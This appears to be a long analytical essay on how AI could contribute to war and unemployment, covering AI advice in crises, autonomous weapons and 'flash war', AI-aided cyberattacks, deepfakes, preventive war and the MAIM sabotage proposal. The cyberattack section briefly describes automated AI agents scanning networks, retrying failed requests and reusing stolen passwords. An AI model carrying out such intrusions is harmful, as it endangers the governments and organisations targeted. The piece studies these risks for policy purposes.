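Governments could test how much AI advice matters by running crisis exercises with real officials and giving an AI adviser to half of the teams, chosen at random. More games between models won't answer that question. For some of the teams with an adviser, the organisers would plant a mistake in the advice, such as treating one faulty sensor report as two independent ones. If those teams escalated far more often than teams without an adviser, deference would be a serious danger. The scenario would be much less plausible if they caught the mistake and escalated no more often.

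It would also help to know which steps of the process already involve language models. An AI that corrects the grammar in a briefing has much less influence than one that selects the three options the president sees. Jensen and colleagues argue for testing the complete systems that officials use, including their instructions and documents, because these may behave differently from the model alone.

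The most valuable records would come from ordinary crises, such as a border clash or a naval standoff, in which officials asked a model for advice and then had to act. A government could publish how often officials changed their plans because of the advice and how often they rejected it, without revealing what the model had recommended.

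## Autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and fake evidence as causes of war

AI could also help start a war without advising anyone. It could open fire with weapons it controls, break into a rival's computers, or fake a recording that a government believes is real.

Much of the evidence people give for these dangers concerns wars that had already begun. Drones have killed many soldiers in Ukraine, but they aren't why Russia invaded. Showing that AI caused a war would require evidence that the war probably wouldn't have happened without it.

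Autonomous weapons might cause wars indirectly, by making governments more willing to start them if they can risk machines instead of soldiers. James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found in experiments that Americans supported drone strikes more than sending ground troops. But unmanned weapons can also make it easier to avoid escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he said would have killed 150 people, which he called disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If the aircraft had carried a crew, he might well have decided differently.

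### Flash war

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, discusses the danger of a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018). Suppose two rivals station armed drones near each other in peacetime, and both let the software return fire without human approval. One drone mistakes a sudden turn for an attack and shoots. The other side's drones shoot back, more drones respond, and both sides lose ships and sailors before any officer understands what is happening. Their leaders then treat the exchange as the start of a war.

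Whether such an exchange grows depends on the instructions each side has given its weapons, and neither side knows the other's. If every response is 20% stronger than the last, the tenth is about six times as strong as the original shot, but if every response is 20% weaker, the tenth has only about a tenth of the original strength. Speed alone wouldn't make the exchange grow, but automation determines whether ten responses take ten days or ten seconds, and so whether people have time to step in.

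The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the American regulators' report, an investment firm's program began selling 75,000 stock futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It sold faster when more contracts were changing hands, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of these contracts and resold them to each other. They traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, though their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The selling program responded to this activity by selling faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. The futures price began to recover after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

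The crash is good evidence that simple programs can together produce a result none of their owners wanted, but it is weaker evidence about war. A trade takes a fraction of a second, while a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to cover 100 kilometres. Trading programs also buy and sell all day, but most weapons go unused for years.

After a clash, people still have to decide whether to go to war. In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley and at least 24 died, but neither government went to war.

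War is more dangerous than the market in that nobody can pause two navies at once or undo the sinking of a ship. The five-second pause in trading worked because a single exchange ran all trading in the contract, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in other securities.

No publicly known case exists of rival states' autonomous weapons starting to fight each other in peacetime. In 2003, a Patriot system fired on a British jet it had mistaken for a missile, but this is only a partial precedent because a human crew approved the shot, the war had already begun, and no British weapon fired back. The most direct evidence that such a "flash war" could happen comes from a RAND war game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended. A single game is thin evidence, so the case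 for flash war still rests mostly on theory.

### How autonomous the weapons are

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. By that definition, some autonomous weapons are decades old, and many drones that people call autonomous don't qualify.

| Weapon | What the software decides |
|---|---|
| Phalanx gun on warships | In automatic mode, which incoming missiles or aircraft to shoot |
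| Israel's Harpy drone | Which radar to attack within an area its operators have chosen |
| Drones with terminal guidance in Ukraine | How to reach a target the pilot has already picked, even if jamming cuts the radio link |
| Kargu-2 drone in Libya, 2020 | Possibly which target to attack |

UN investigators wrote in 2021 that weapons such as the Kargu-2 were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. They didn't establish that one had killed anybody that way. Activists say that armed drones that can strike on their own have been used in conflict zones, but only in a few instances (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

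An automatic gun on a ship in disputed waters poses a greater risk of flash war than a drone hunting tanks in the middle of a war, because the gun may be authorized to fire before any war has begun.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command requires legislation, but the two officials who signed the memo wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't act.

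Despite the name, the memo's mission is to build large numbers of cheap "unmanned capabilities". An unmanned aircraft can have a pilot on the ground who makes every decision to fire. But large numbers create pressure to automate. A force that kept 10,000 drones in the air around the clock, with one pilot for each, would need 30,000 pilots working eight-hour shifts. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

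International rules are still some way off. On 21 November 2026 governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Decisions under the convention governing the talks need consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block the final text.

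Rivals could reduce the risk of flash war without banning autonomous weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other at sea, because close encounters had become dangerous. Scharre and Michael Horowitz have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, which might cover how a drone should signal what it is doing or how far it should stay from a rival's ships. The major powers would have to concede much less than under a ban.

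### AI-aided cyberattacks

For a cyberattack to start a war, someone has to break into an important system and do serious damage. The victim must then blame a foreign government and retaliate with force. AI has made the break-in easier, and plenty of evidence of this emerged in 2026.

AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and in Java, which many big companies depend on. Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they fix it in time. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that hackers now use language models to take security updates apart. An update shows attackers what was wrong with the old version, so they can attack everyone who hasn't installed the update. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in the article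 that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them.

Attackers are also using AI to run the break-ins themselves. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of largely automated attacks since at least October on government, law enforcement and other critical organisations. In these attacks, an agent scans a network, quickly changes requests that fail, and uses any passwords it finds to get further in. "Super intelligence" here just means artificial intelligence. The FBI uses the term because of an executive order, as *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains.

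People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News. The FBI didn't name any victims or say who was responsible.

The break-ins are documented, but there is no known case of one leading to a war. The Stuxnet worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed around 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges by 2010, and Iran didn't go to war over it. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, which Western governments blamed on Russia's military, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, and the United States responded with sanctions. Israel bombed a building in Gaza in May 2019, saying Hamas hackers worked there, but the two sides had already been exchanging rockets and air strikes for days.

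Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with the same effects. Americans might be less restrained after a cyberattack that killed thousands of people, which has not yet happened.

AI could also weaken the restraint by making it harder to know whom to blame. The FBI published more than a hundred internet addresses linked to the recent attacks but warned that an address may since have passed to a harmless user. Attackers can also disguise their tools as authorised security scans. If many more groups can mount sophisticated attacks, an attack's sophistication is no longer much evidence that a government was behind it.

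Because automated attacks move so fast, the FBI recommends automatic defences that cut off stolen credentials and isolate infected machines before a person reviews the case. These defences act only on the victim's own network, so they don't amount to a flash war in cyberspace. Automatic retaliation would be much more dangerous. In 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), said the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could strike back without a human decision. He pointed out that attackers could route an attack through another country, so the program might hit an innocent hospital.

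### The outages of November 2026

A government could also retaliate for a cyberattack that never happened. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that a cyberattack caused any of these failures.

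The FBI director, the director of national intelligence and the Defense Department joined a call because they at first feared that another country had attacked the FAA, according to Ma (2026), in *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming*. Officials also activated the White House Situation Room. The fear was reasonable because routers across the air traffic system were receiving more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and flooding a network with requests is a common form of attack.

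The circumstances made an attack seem even more likely. Iran had threatened cyberattacks in retaliation for the American war against it, and hackers had recently spoiled food at US military bases by warming the freezers. Real intruders got into an unclassified CIA system, and hackers reportedly breached an Air Force cloud platform (Weaver, 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force computing platform*, 27 November).

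Officials nevertheless quickly and correctly concluded that it was not an attack. Intelligence agencies looked for the online chatter and traces that usually accompany an attack and found none. The FAA then took the site where the flood had begun offline, and the network recovered. The recovery was useful evidence against an attack, although taking a hacked router offline might have had the same effect. By the next day, the FAA's head was saying that everyone had concluded it was "not a cyber issue".

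Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy was more careful on the Sunday, saying the FBI might still find something. *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have* (Ma, 2026) also reported that a second router, in Texas, had started sending data into the network at the same time as the faulty one in Arkansas, though a contractor had upgraded it weeks before. On 1 December, 18 days after the ground stop, AP's *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026) reported the contractor's explanation that incompatible routers had flooded the network.

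The number of outages was weaker evidence of an attack than it seemed. Suppose, for illustration, that newsworthy outages happen at random, twice a week on average. A week with seven or more would then occur about once every four years without any common cause. Some clusters are bound to occur by chance, whatever the true rate. Some of the outages may also have shared an innocent cause. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton blamed the NSA's outage on patching after the PHP alert, which caused some systems to "not come back up". AI can therefore cause failures that look like attacks by finding flaws that everyone then rushes to fix.

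The November outages suggest that officials can tell a failure from an attack when they have a day or two to investigate. They had that time because grounding aircraft is safe and nobody expected missiles to follow. Telling the two apart would have been harder if the NSA's classified network had failed during a standoff between two armies.

In February 1998, when the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, apparently through an internet provider in the Middle East. Some officials suspected Iraq, but within weeks investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had mentored them.

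### Fake recordings in a crisis

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms on a Ukrainian television channel's website. The head didn't match the body, and the government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear. Zelensky quickly posted a real video dismissing it, and there is no sign that any unit surrendered in response. Even a convincing version could not have caused the war, which had already started.

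Fakes also spread during the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. In the best-known deepfake, a Pakistani military spokesman seemed to admit losing two fighter jets. The video drew hundreds of thousands of views, and some Indian news outlets repeated the claim. But much of the false material did not involve AI. Social media users passed off video game clips as combat footage, and Indian television channels reported an attack on the port of Karachi that never took place. The fighting followed a massacre of 26 people in Kashmir that both governments knew was real, and it ended in a ceasefire on 10 May. No public evidence suggests that a deepfake changed either government's decisions.

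No government seems to have reported a deepfake changing a military decision in 2026 either. The closest case from the November outages was a rumour that AI had caused them. Tangermann (2026) recounts in *The NSA’s Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information* that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that he had "talked to one guy in the tech industry" who blamed AI. Since a cabinet member repeated a claim with so little support, even a crude forgery might be believed.

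Older hoaxes make the danger more plausible. In November 2008, two days after the terrorist attacks in Mumbai began, someone claiming to be India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The alarm subsided after the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, contacted the real minister, who denied making the call. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too.

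These cases show that a fake can change a government's military posture or provoke a nuclear warning. AI would have made the phone call more convincing, and such calls are now cheap to make. In June 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers and other people. American officials described the attempt as unsuccessful.

Nobody has documented the next step, in which a government attacks before anyone checks the evidence. Governments have better ways to check than most fraud victims do, including satellites, spies and hotlines. An army can also require orders to carry a secret code, which a forged video of a president ordering an invasion wouldn't contain. Fakes are more likely to lead to war by swaying the public, for instance if a fake video of a massacre makes it politically impossible for a leader to wait.

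A government that already wants a war doesn't need to be deceived into starting one. In 1939, after Hitler had decided to invade Poland, the SS staged a Polish attack on a German radio station, and Hitler cited border incidents as he invaded. A deepfake could serve as the same kind of pretext, but without it the government would probably still invade and justify the invasion some other way.

### Real recordings that people dismiss as fake

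Deepfakes also let people dismiss genuine evidence. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend". For example, a president might record a truthful message denying that his country launched an attack. If the other side's generals assume that a computer made it, they will disregard a statement that might have ended the crisis.

In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had been out of sight for weeks after a stroke when his office released a New Year video at the end of 2018. He looked odd, and some opponents called it a deepfake, though nobody has shown that it was. A week later, a group of soldiers attempted a coup and failed. Their leader said the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern, but a real video of a sick president could have raised the same doubts. So even this case, which writers on deepfakes often cite, doesn't establish that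 disbelief in a genuine recording led to violence.

In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians gained support by calling a true scandal misinformation when people had read about it, but generally not when they had seen it on video. As fake video improves, real video may become less effective at countering such denials.

Governments may be in more danger from dismissing real messages as fake than from believing fake ones. An official who sees a shocking recording can often wait for confirmation, but one who wrongly dismisses a rival's reassurance may see no reason to check it. A hotline agreed in advance helps in both cases because it lets officials check with the rival directly, just as calling back on a known number defeats a voice clone.

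### What investigators would have to find

Regulators used detailed trading records for their report on the flash crash, which they published less than five months later. To confirm a flash war, investigators would need similar records from both sides' weapons, showing that each fired in response to the other and that no person had ordered it. Rivals are unlikely to share these records. A published inquiry into a smaller incident, such as two drones exchanging fire over disputed waters, would still be a serious warning, especially if commanders had tried to stop the shooting and couldn't.

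A review of the FAA case could reveal more about mistaken retaliation by publishing what the Defense Department did between the first alarm and the moment the FAA isolated the router. If any forces went on higher alert in that time, a faulty installation caused a military reaction. For real cyberattacks, the strongest evidence would be records of a government responding to one with force outside an existing war, especially if investigators later found that the government had blamed the wrong country.

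The sequence of events is the most important evidence of whether a fake recording caused a war. An inquiry would have to establish when the leaders saw the recording, when they ordered the attack and when they learned that the recording was fake. It would also need to examine their earlier plans, since a leader who had already chosen a date for the invasion wasn't deceived into invading.

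## Attacking a rival before its AI gets too strong

AI could also cause a war without any machine malfunctioning or any recording being faked. If a government believes that a rival will soon have AI powerful enough to dominate it permanently, it might attack now, while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this a preventive war. Fear of the AI could start one before the AI exists.

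German leaders were willing to risk a general war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing military power. The race between the United States and China to build better AI could create a similar fear, since the country that falls behind may think its position will only get worse.

### A promise nobody can enforce

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so there should be some peaceful deal that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why they may still fail to agree on one. A rising state can promise to treat its rival well in the future, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is stronger. The declining state attacks to avoid the terms it would later have to accept in peacetime, even though it may understand its rival's intentions perfectly and not expect an invasion.

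Suppose two states compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war today, and the winner takes the prize in both periods. War therefore gives the declining state an expected 0.7 per period, or 1.3 in total after subtracting 0.1 for losses from the fighting.

If the declining state waits, the most its rival can offer today is everything in dispute. Later, the rival will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting at that point.

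| Choice of the declining state | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Wait, with a 50% chance of winning later | 1 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Wait, with a 10% chance of winning later | 1 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 1.0 |

The declining state keeps the peace if it expects later odds of 50%, and attacks if it expects 10%. The tipping point is 40%.

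Even with later odds of 10%, both states would prefer a different deal to war. If the declining state got 0.7 of the prize in each period, it would end up with 1.4 and its rival with 0.6. War would give the rival only 0.5, assuming it also loses 0.1 by fighting. But in the second period, the rising state would have no reason to give 0.7 to a country that would gain nothing by fighting, and both sides know this in advance.

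Real governments are less certain about the future. If the declining state thinks its odds will either stay at 70% or fall to 10%, it should attack only if it considers the fall more than 50% likely. That threshold depends heavily on how long the rival's dominance would last. If the prize lasted ten periods instead of two, a 6% chance of the fall would be enough to justify an attack.

Fearon doesn't think this logic caused the First World War by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But it made them more willing to risk war. The AI race could do the same to leaders in a dispute about something else. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. China claims Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's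 advanced chips.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear weapons

Fearon's model applies to AI only if AI brings a large advantage quickly. The rival must also foresee this advantage and be able to prevent it by attacking.

Fearon himself doubts that the advantage would be large enough. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome a nuclear-armed rival, a country would need AI that could destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

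Either would require thousands of steps to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. A worried rival could make the operation harder by adding decoys or hiding weapons in the ocean. It could also smuggle small bombs into the other country, as traffickers smuggle cocaine. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state's later bargaining position would still be much better than in the example's 10% case.

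Nuclear weapons also greatly increase what a state would lose by attacking now. In the two-period example, a state facing later odds of 10% should stay at peace if its losses from war would exceed 0.4. If the prize lasted ten periods, it should accept losses of up to 6. A government that expects permanent subjugation may therefore take risks it would reject if it expected the harm to last only a decade. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless computing. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

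Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can actually do. This makes Fearon's argument less reassuring, because his reasons for thinking that nuclear deterrence would survive, however good, can prevent a war only if frightened leaders accept them.

### A lead of a few months

The shift in power might also be too small or too brief to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. They add that China could probably steal a leading model, since a model is a set of files.

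Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a short lead could still become a huge advantage if AI took over AI research. Suppose the leader's software doubles in quality every four months and its rival stays three months behind. The leader's software is then about 1.7 times as good. If automated research cut the doubling time to two weeks, the same three-month gap would make it about 90 times as good.

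That calculation assumes that software will improve at a speed nobody has observed. To turn a brilliant drone design into an advantage in war, a country also has to build factories and train soldiers, which gives the rival time to respond. Cyberattacks would leave the rival less time, because software can be put to use almost at once.

China may also be content to come second. Mueller suggests it could let American companies make the discoveries, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to use faster. A Chinese attack on American laboratories would then destroy work that China wanted to copy. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but warn that American talk of a race could change this.

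### Seeing inside a laboratory

A government can't attack to stop an advance it hasn't noticed. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its computers are doing or whether a researcher has found a better training method. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 AI Frontiers essay by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, partly because its makers needed much less computing power than their American rivals.

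Arnold says the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and think China was trying to build superintelligence. Or it might overlook a real breakthrough until it was too late. He fears that each side would attack early because it couldn't rule out missing a breakthrough by the other.

Uncertainty can also hold governments back. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction won't start a war to prevent it, which Rendall and colleagues give as a reason to doubt that preventive war is likely. The danger would probably be greatest after leaders start to take superintelligence seriously but before they can reliably check on each other. Evidence of fast progress, such as METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, may bring that time closer.

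### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for avoiding such a war relies on the threat of attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. They argue that if one country makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that this threat should deter countries from trying.

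The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. A country practising MAIM instead threatens to disable its rival's AI before anyone can use it. It might begin with cyberattacks and, if they failed, launch missile strikes on data centres. To keep this from escalating, the three propose that governments discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, let each other verify what their data centres are doing, and build those centres away from cities.

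Hendrycks and Khoja think current AI projects are easy targets. The most advanced models require billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in buildings so large and hot that they would be hard to put underground. Wildeford and Delaney answer that a country could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the work elsewhere. The attack would only delay the project unless it also destroyed every copy of the model.

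Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make one of the best criticisms in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project from sabotage is expensive and would slow it down. That may be true, but slowing a country down achieves much less than deterring it. The threat would be more persuasive if stopping brought a reward, such as the rival stopping too.

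Critics also doubt that anyone could say when sabotage would be justified, because AI improves in many small steps, none as obvious as a missile launch. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement. That rule would be hard to apply to a company like Anthropic, where Claude already leads about a quarter of the research but none of it is fully autonomous. A foreign government would have to learn such figures through spying, then decide how close to full autonomy the research could get before sabotage was justified.

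In *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis questions whether governments could monitor such limits and whether sabotage could stop progress. A government might also have little time to decide whether to attack. Abecassis has argued that self-improving AI could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, which would leave time to act.

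A government might also not carry out its threat. American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would be taking an enormous risk by crippling an American AI company. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that vague threats can still work, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But there the United States is threatening to punish an attack on itself, whereas under MAIM a country would have to attack first, over something its rival considered ordinary research.

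### What happened when states bombed reactors

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Countries have attacked nuclear programmes several times, with mixed results.

| Target | Attacker | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Israel | Iraq didn't strike back, but began a larger, secret weapons programme |
| Syria's al-Kibar reactor, 2007 | Israel | Syria didn't strike back, and nobody has found evidence that it rebuilt the reactor |
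| Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire |

The attack on Osirak may even have made matters worse. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's effort to build a bomb became much more determined afterwards. A country whose data centres were bombed might likewise turn its commercial AI industry into a secret military project.

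None of the three targets had nuclear weapons. Neither did China in the early 1960s, when American officials considered attacking its nuclear programme. The Kennedy administration raised the idea of joint action with the Soviet Union in 1963 but did not get its agreement. Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The United States had an overwhelming military advantage and a specific weapon to fear, and still chose to wait. Attacking China today would be far more dangerous, and the threat from its AI would be much less certain.

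### Strikes and reassurance in 2026

In September, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the United States to prepare for possible strikes on Chinese data centres, according to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps* reports that Stokes calls such strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

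The Chinese reaction left out that warning. 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) says the report exposes America's "black hand", and its headline cites an AI expert who attributes the idea to American desperation. It also reports that Stokes wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to assess what intelligence such strikes would require. His proposal isn't government policy, and armies plan for many wars they never fight. But Chinese planners can't be sure the US won't attack, especially when President Trump says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

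Other researchers are working directly on Fearon's problem by asking how a country with superior AI could make its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes that this would be very hard if China were confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. It would be easier if China were unsure, because the United States would only have to reassure China enough to keep it from attacking.

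Under Fearon's model, a rising state could reassure its rival by giving away some of its new strength. In the example, it could prevent war by keeping its rival's later odds at 40% or more. Sharing an advanced AI model might do this, though companies would object and the model might also help criminals. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States better able to withstand shocks, whoever is ahead. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack beforehand.

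### Signs that governments are preparing to attack

A secret threat deters nobody, so a government that adopted MAIM would probably announce it. The clearest sign would be an official statement naming a kind of AI development that would justify an attack. Orders to identify which of a rival's data centres train its best models would be another sign, though they might stay secret for years.

Air defences around data centres would suggest that their owners feared an attack by another state, especially in places far from any existing war. So would moving AI training into tunnels despite the expense. Guards and fences would be much weaker evidence, since companies also need to keep out thieves.

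Sabotage would be the hardest sign to interpret. Secretly corrupting a rival's training run is an attempt to hold the rival back, but stealing its model narrows the gap and so weakens the motive for war. Bombing a data centre may have nothing to do with AI progress, because armies at war attack all sorts of valuable infrastructure. The clearest case would be a peacetime attack on a site that trained advanced models, soon after the attacker learned of a breakthrough there.

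Preventive war would become less plausible if the United States and China both let inspectors into their largest data centres. It would also be less plausible if AI research sped up greatly without widening the gap between the two countries, because neither would then have much reason to expect the other to dominate permanently.

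## The argument that AI will cause mass unemployment

AI could put most people out of work if employers, one after another, found that software costs less than the people doing the jobs. This would not require a war, a malfunction or any intent to harm. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that Dario Amodei has predicted unemployment of up to 20%.

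That goes much further than his warning about entry-level office jobs. If those jobs are a tenth of all jobs and half of them vanish, American unemployment would rise only from about 4% to about 9%, even if nobody who lost one found other work.

### Losing a job, giving up and earning less

Displacement is the loss of particular jobs or tasks to machines, whether or not the workers find other work. The unemployment rate is the number of people without work who are looking for it, as a share of everyone working or looking. If 96 people are working and four are looking, the rate is 4%. If AI then displaces ten of the workers, the rate stays at 4% if they all find other jobs and rises to 14% if they are all still looking.

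| What the ten do next | Working | Looking | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep looking for work | 86 | 14 | 14% |
| Stop looking | 86 | 4 | 4.4% |
| Take other jobs at lower pay | 96 | 4 | 4% |

In every row, AI displaces ten people, but only the first row's outcome appears as mass unemployment in the official figures. In the second row, the people have left the labour force, and in the third, their wages have fallen. All three outcomes would be bad for them, but each requires different evidence.

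People often use evidence of one of these outcomes to defend a prediction of another. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) estimated American companies' exposure to AI agents from how closely their share prices moved with the use of agents. When a company's exposure was one standard deviation higher, its job postings grew 2.11% less over the next six months, mostly because of junior jobs. This is evidence that some companies are hiring less, but it doesn't show that anyone is unemployed, because the people they didn't hire may be working elsewhere.

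SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from 2021 to early 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the work most exposed to language models. Education, experience and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while hourly rates became better predictors. A skilled translator in such a market may keep working but have to charge less.

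### Seven premises

The full argument for mass unemployment runs as follows:

1. AI can do most of the tasks in most jobs.
2. It does them more cheaply than people.
3. Firms adopt it quickly.
4. Demand for the cheaper products doesn't grow enough to make up for the lost work.
5. When new tasks appear, AI does those too.
6. Displaced workers can't move to other jobs fast enough.
7. Governments don't respond, or respond too late.

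If AI can do the work cheaply and firms adopt it, many people will lose their current jobs. Whether they stay out of work depends on the other four premises.

### How automation creates and destroys work

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the standard way to think about how automation affects jobs in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines, depending on which costs less. An accountant's tasks might include entering receipts, checking for errors and calming a client who owes tax.

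Automation has two opposite effects. The displacement effect occurs when machines take over some tasks, so workers get a smaller share of what the economy produces. The productivity effect occurs when lower costs let customers buy more or spend the savings elsewhere, which raises demand for people in tasks machines still can't do. A third effect comes from new tasks, such as designing websites, which nobody did in 1980.

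Workers' total pay is output multiplied by their share of it. Suppose their share is 80% and AI takes over a quarter of their tasks, which cuts the share to 60%. Output must then grow by a third for total pay to recover. If new tasks raise the share to 70%, growth of 14% is enough.

Technology hurts workers most when it is only slightly cheaper than they are. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so" because they displace people without making the economy much more productive. Supermarket self-checkouts are a likely example, since customers do much of the cashier's work. An excellent AI accountant might do less damage to total pay than a mediocre one that costs 5% less than a person.

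Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that automation reduced the demand for American labour by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by about as much. From 1987 to 2017, they estimate, automation reduced it by about 0.7% a year and new tasks raised it by only half as much. New tasks had therefore stopped fully offsetting automation well before language models arrived.

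### Paid projects from start to finish

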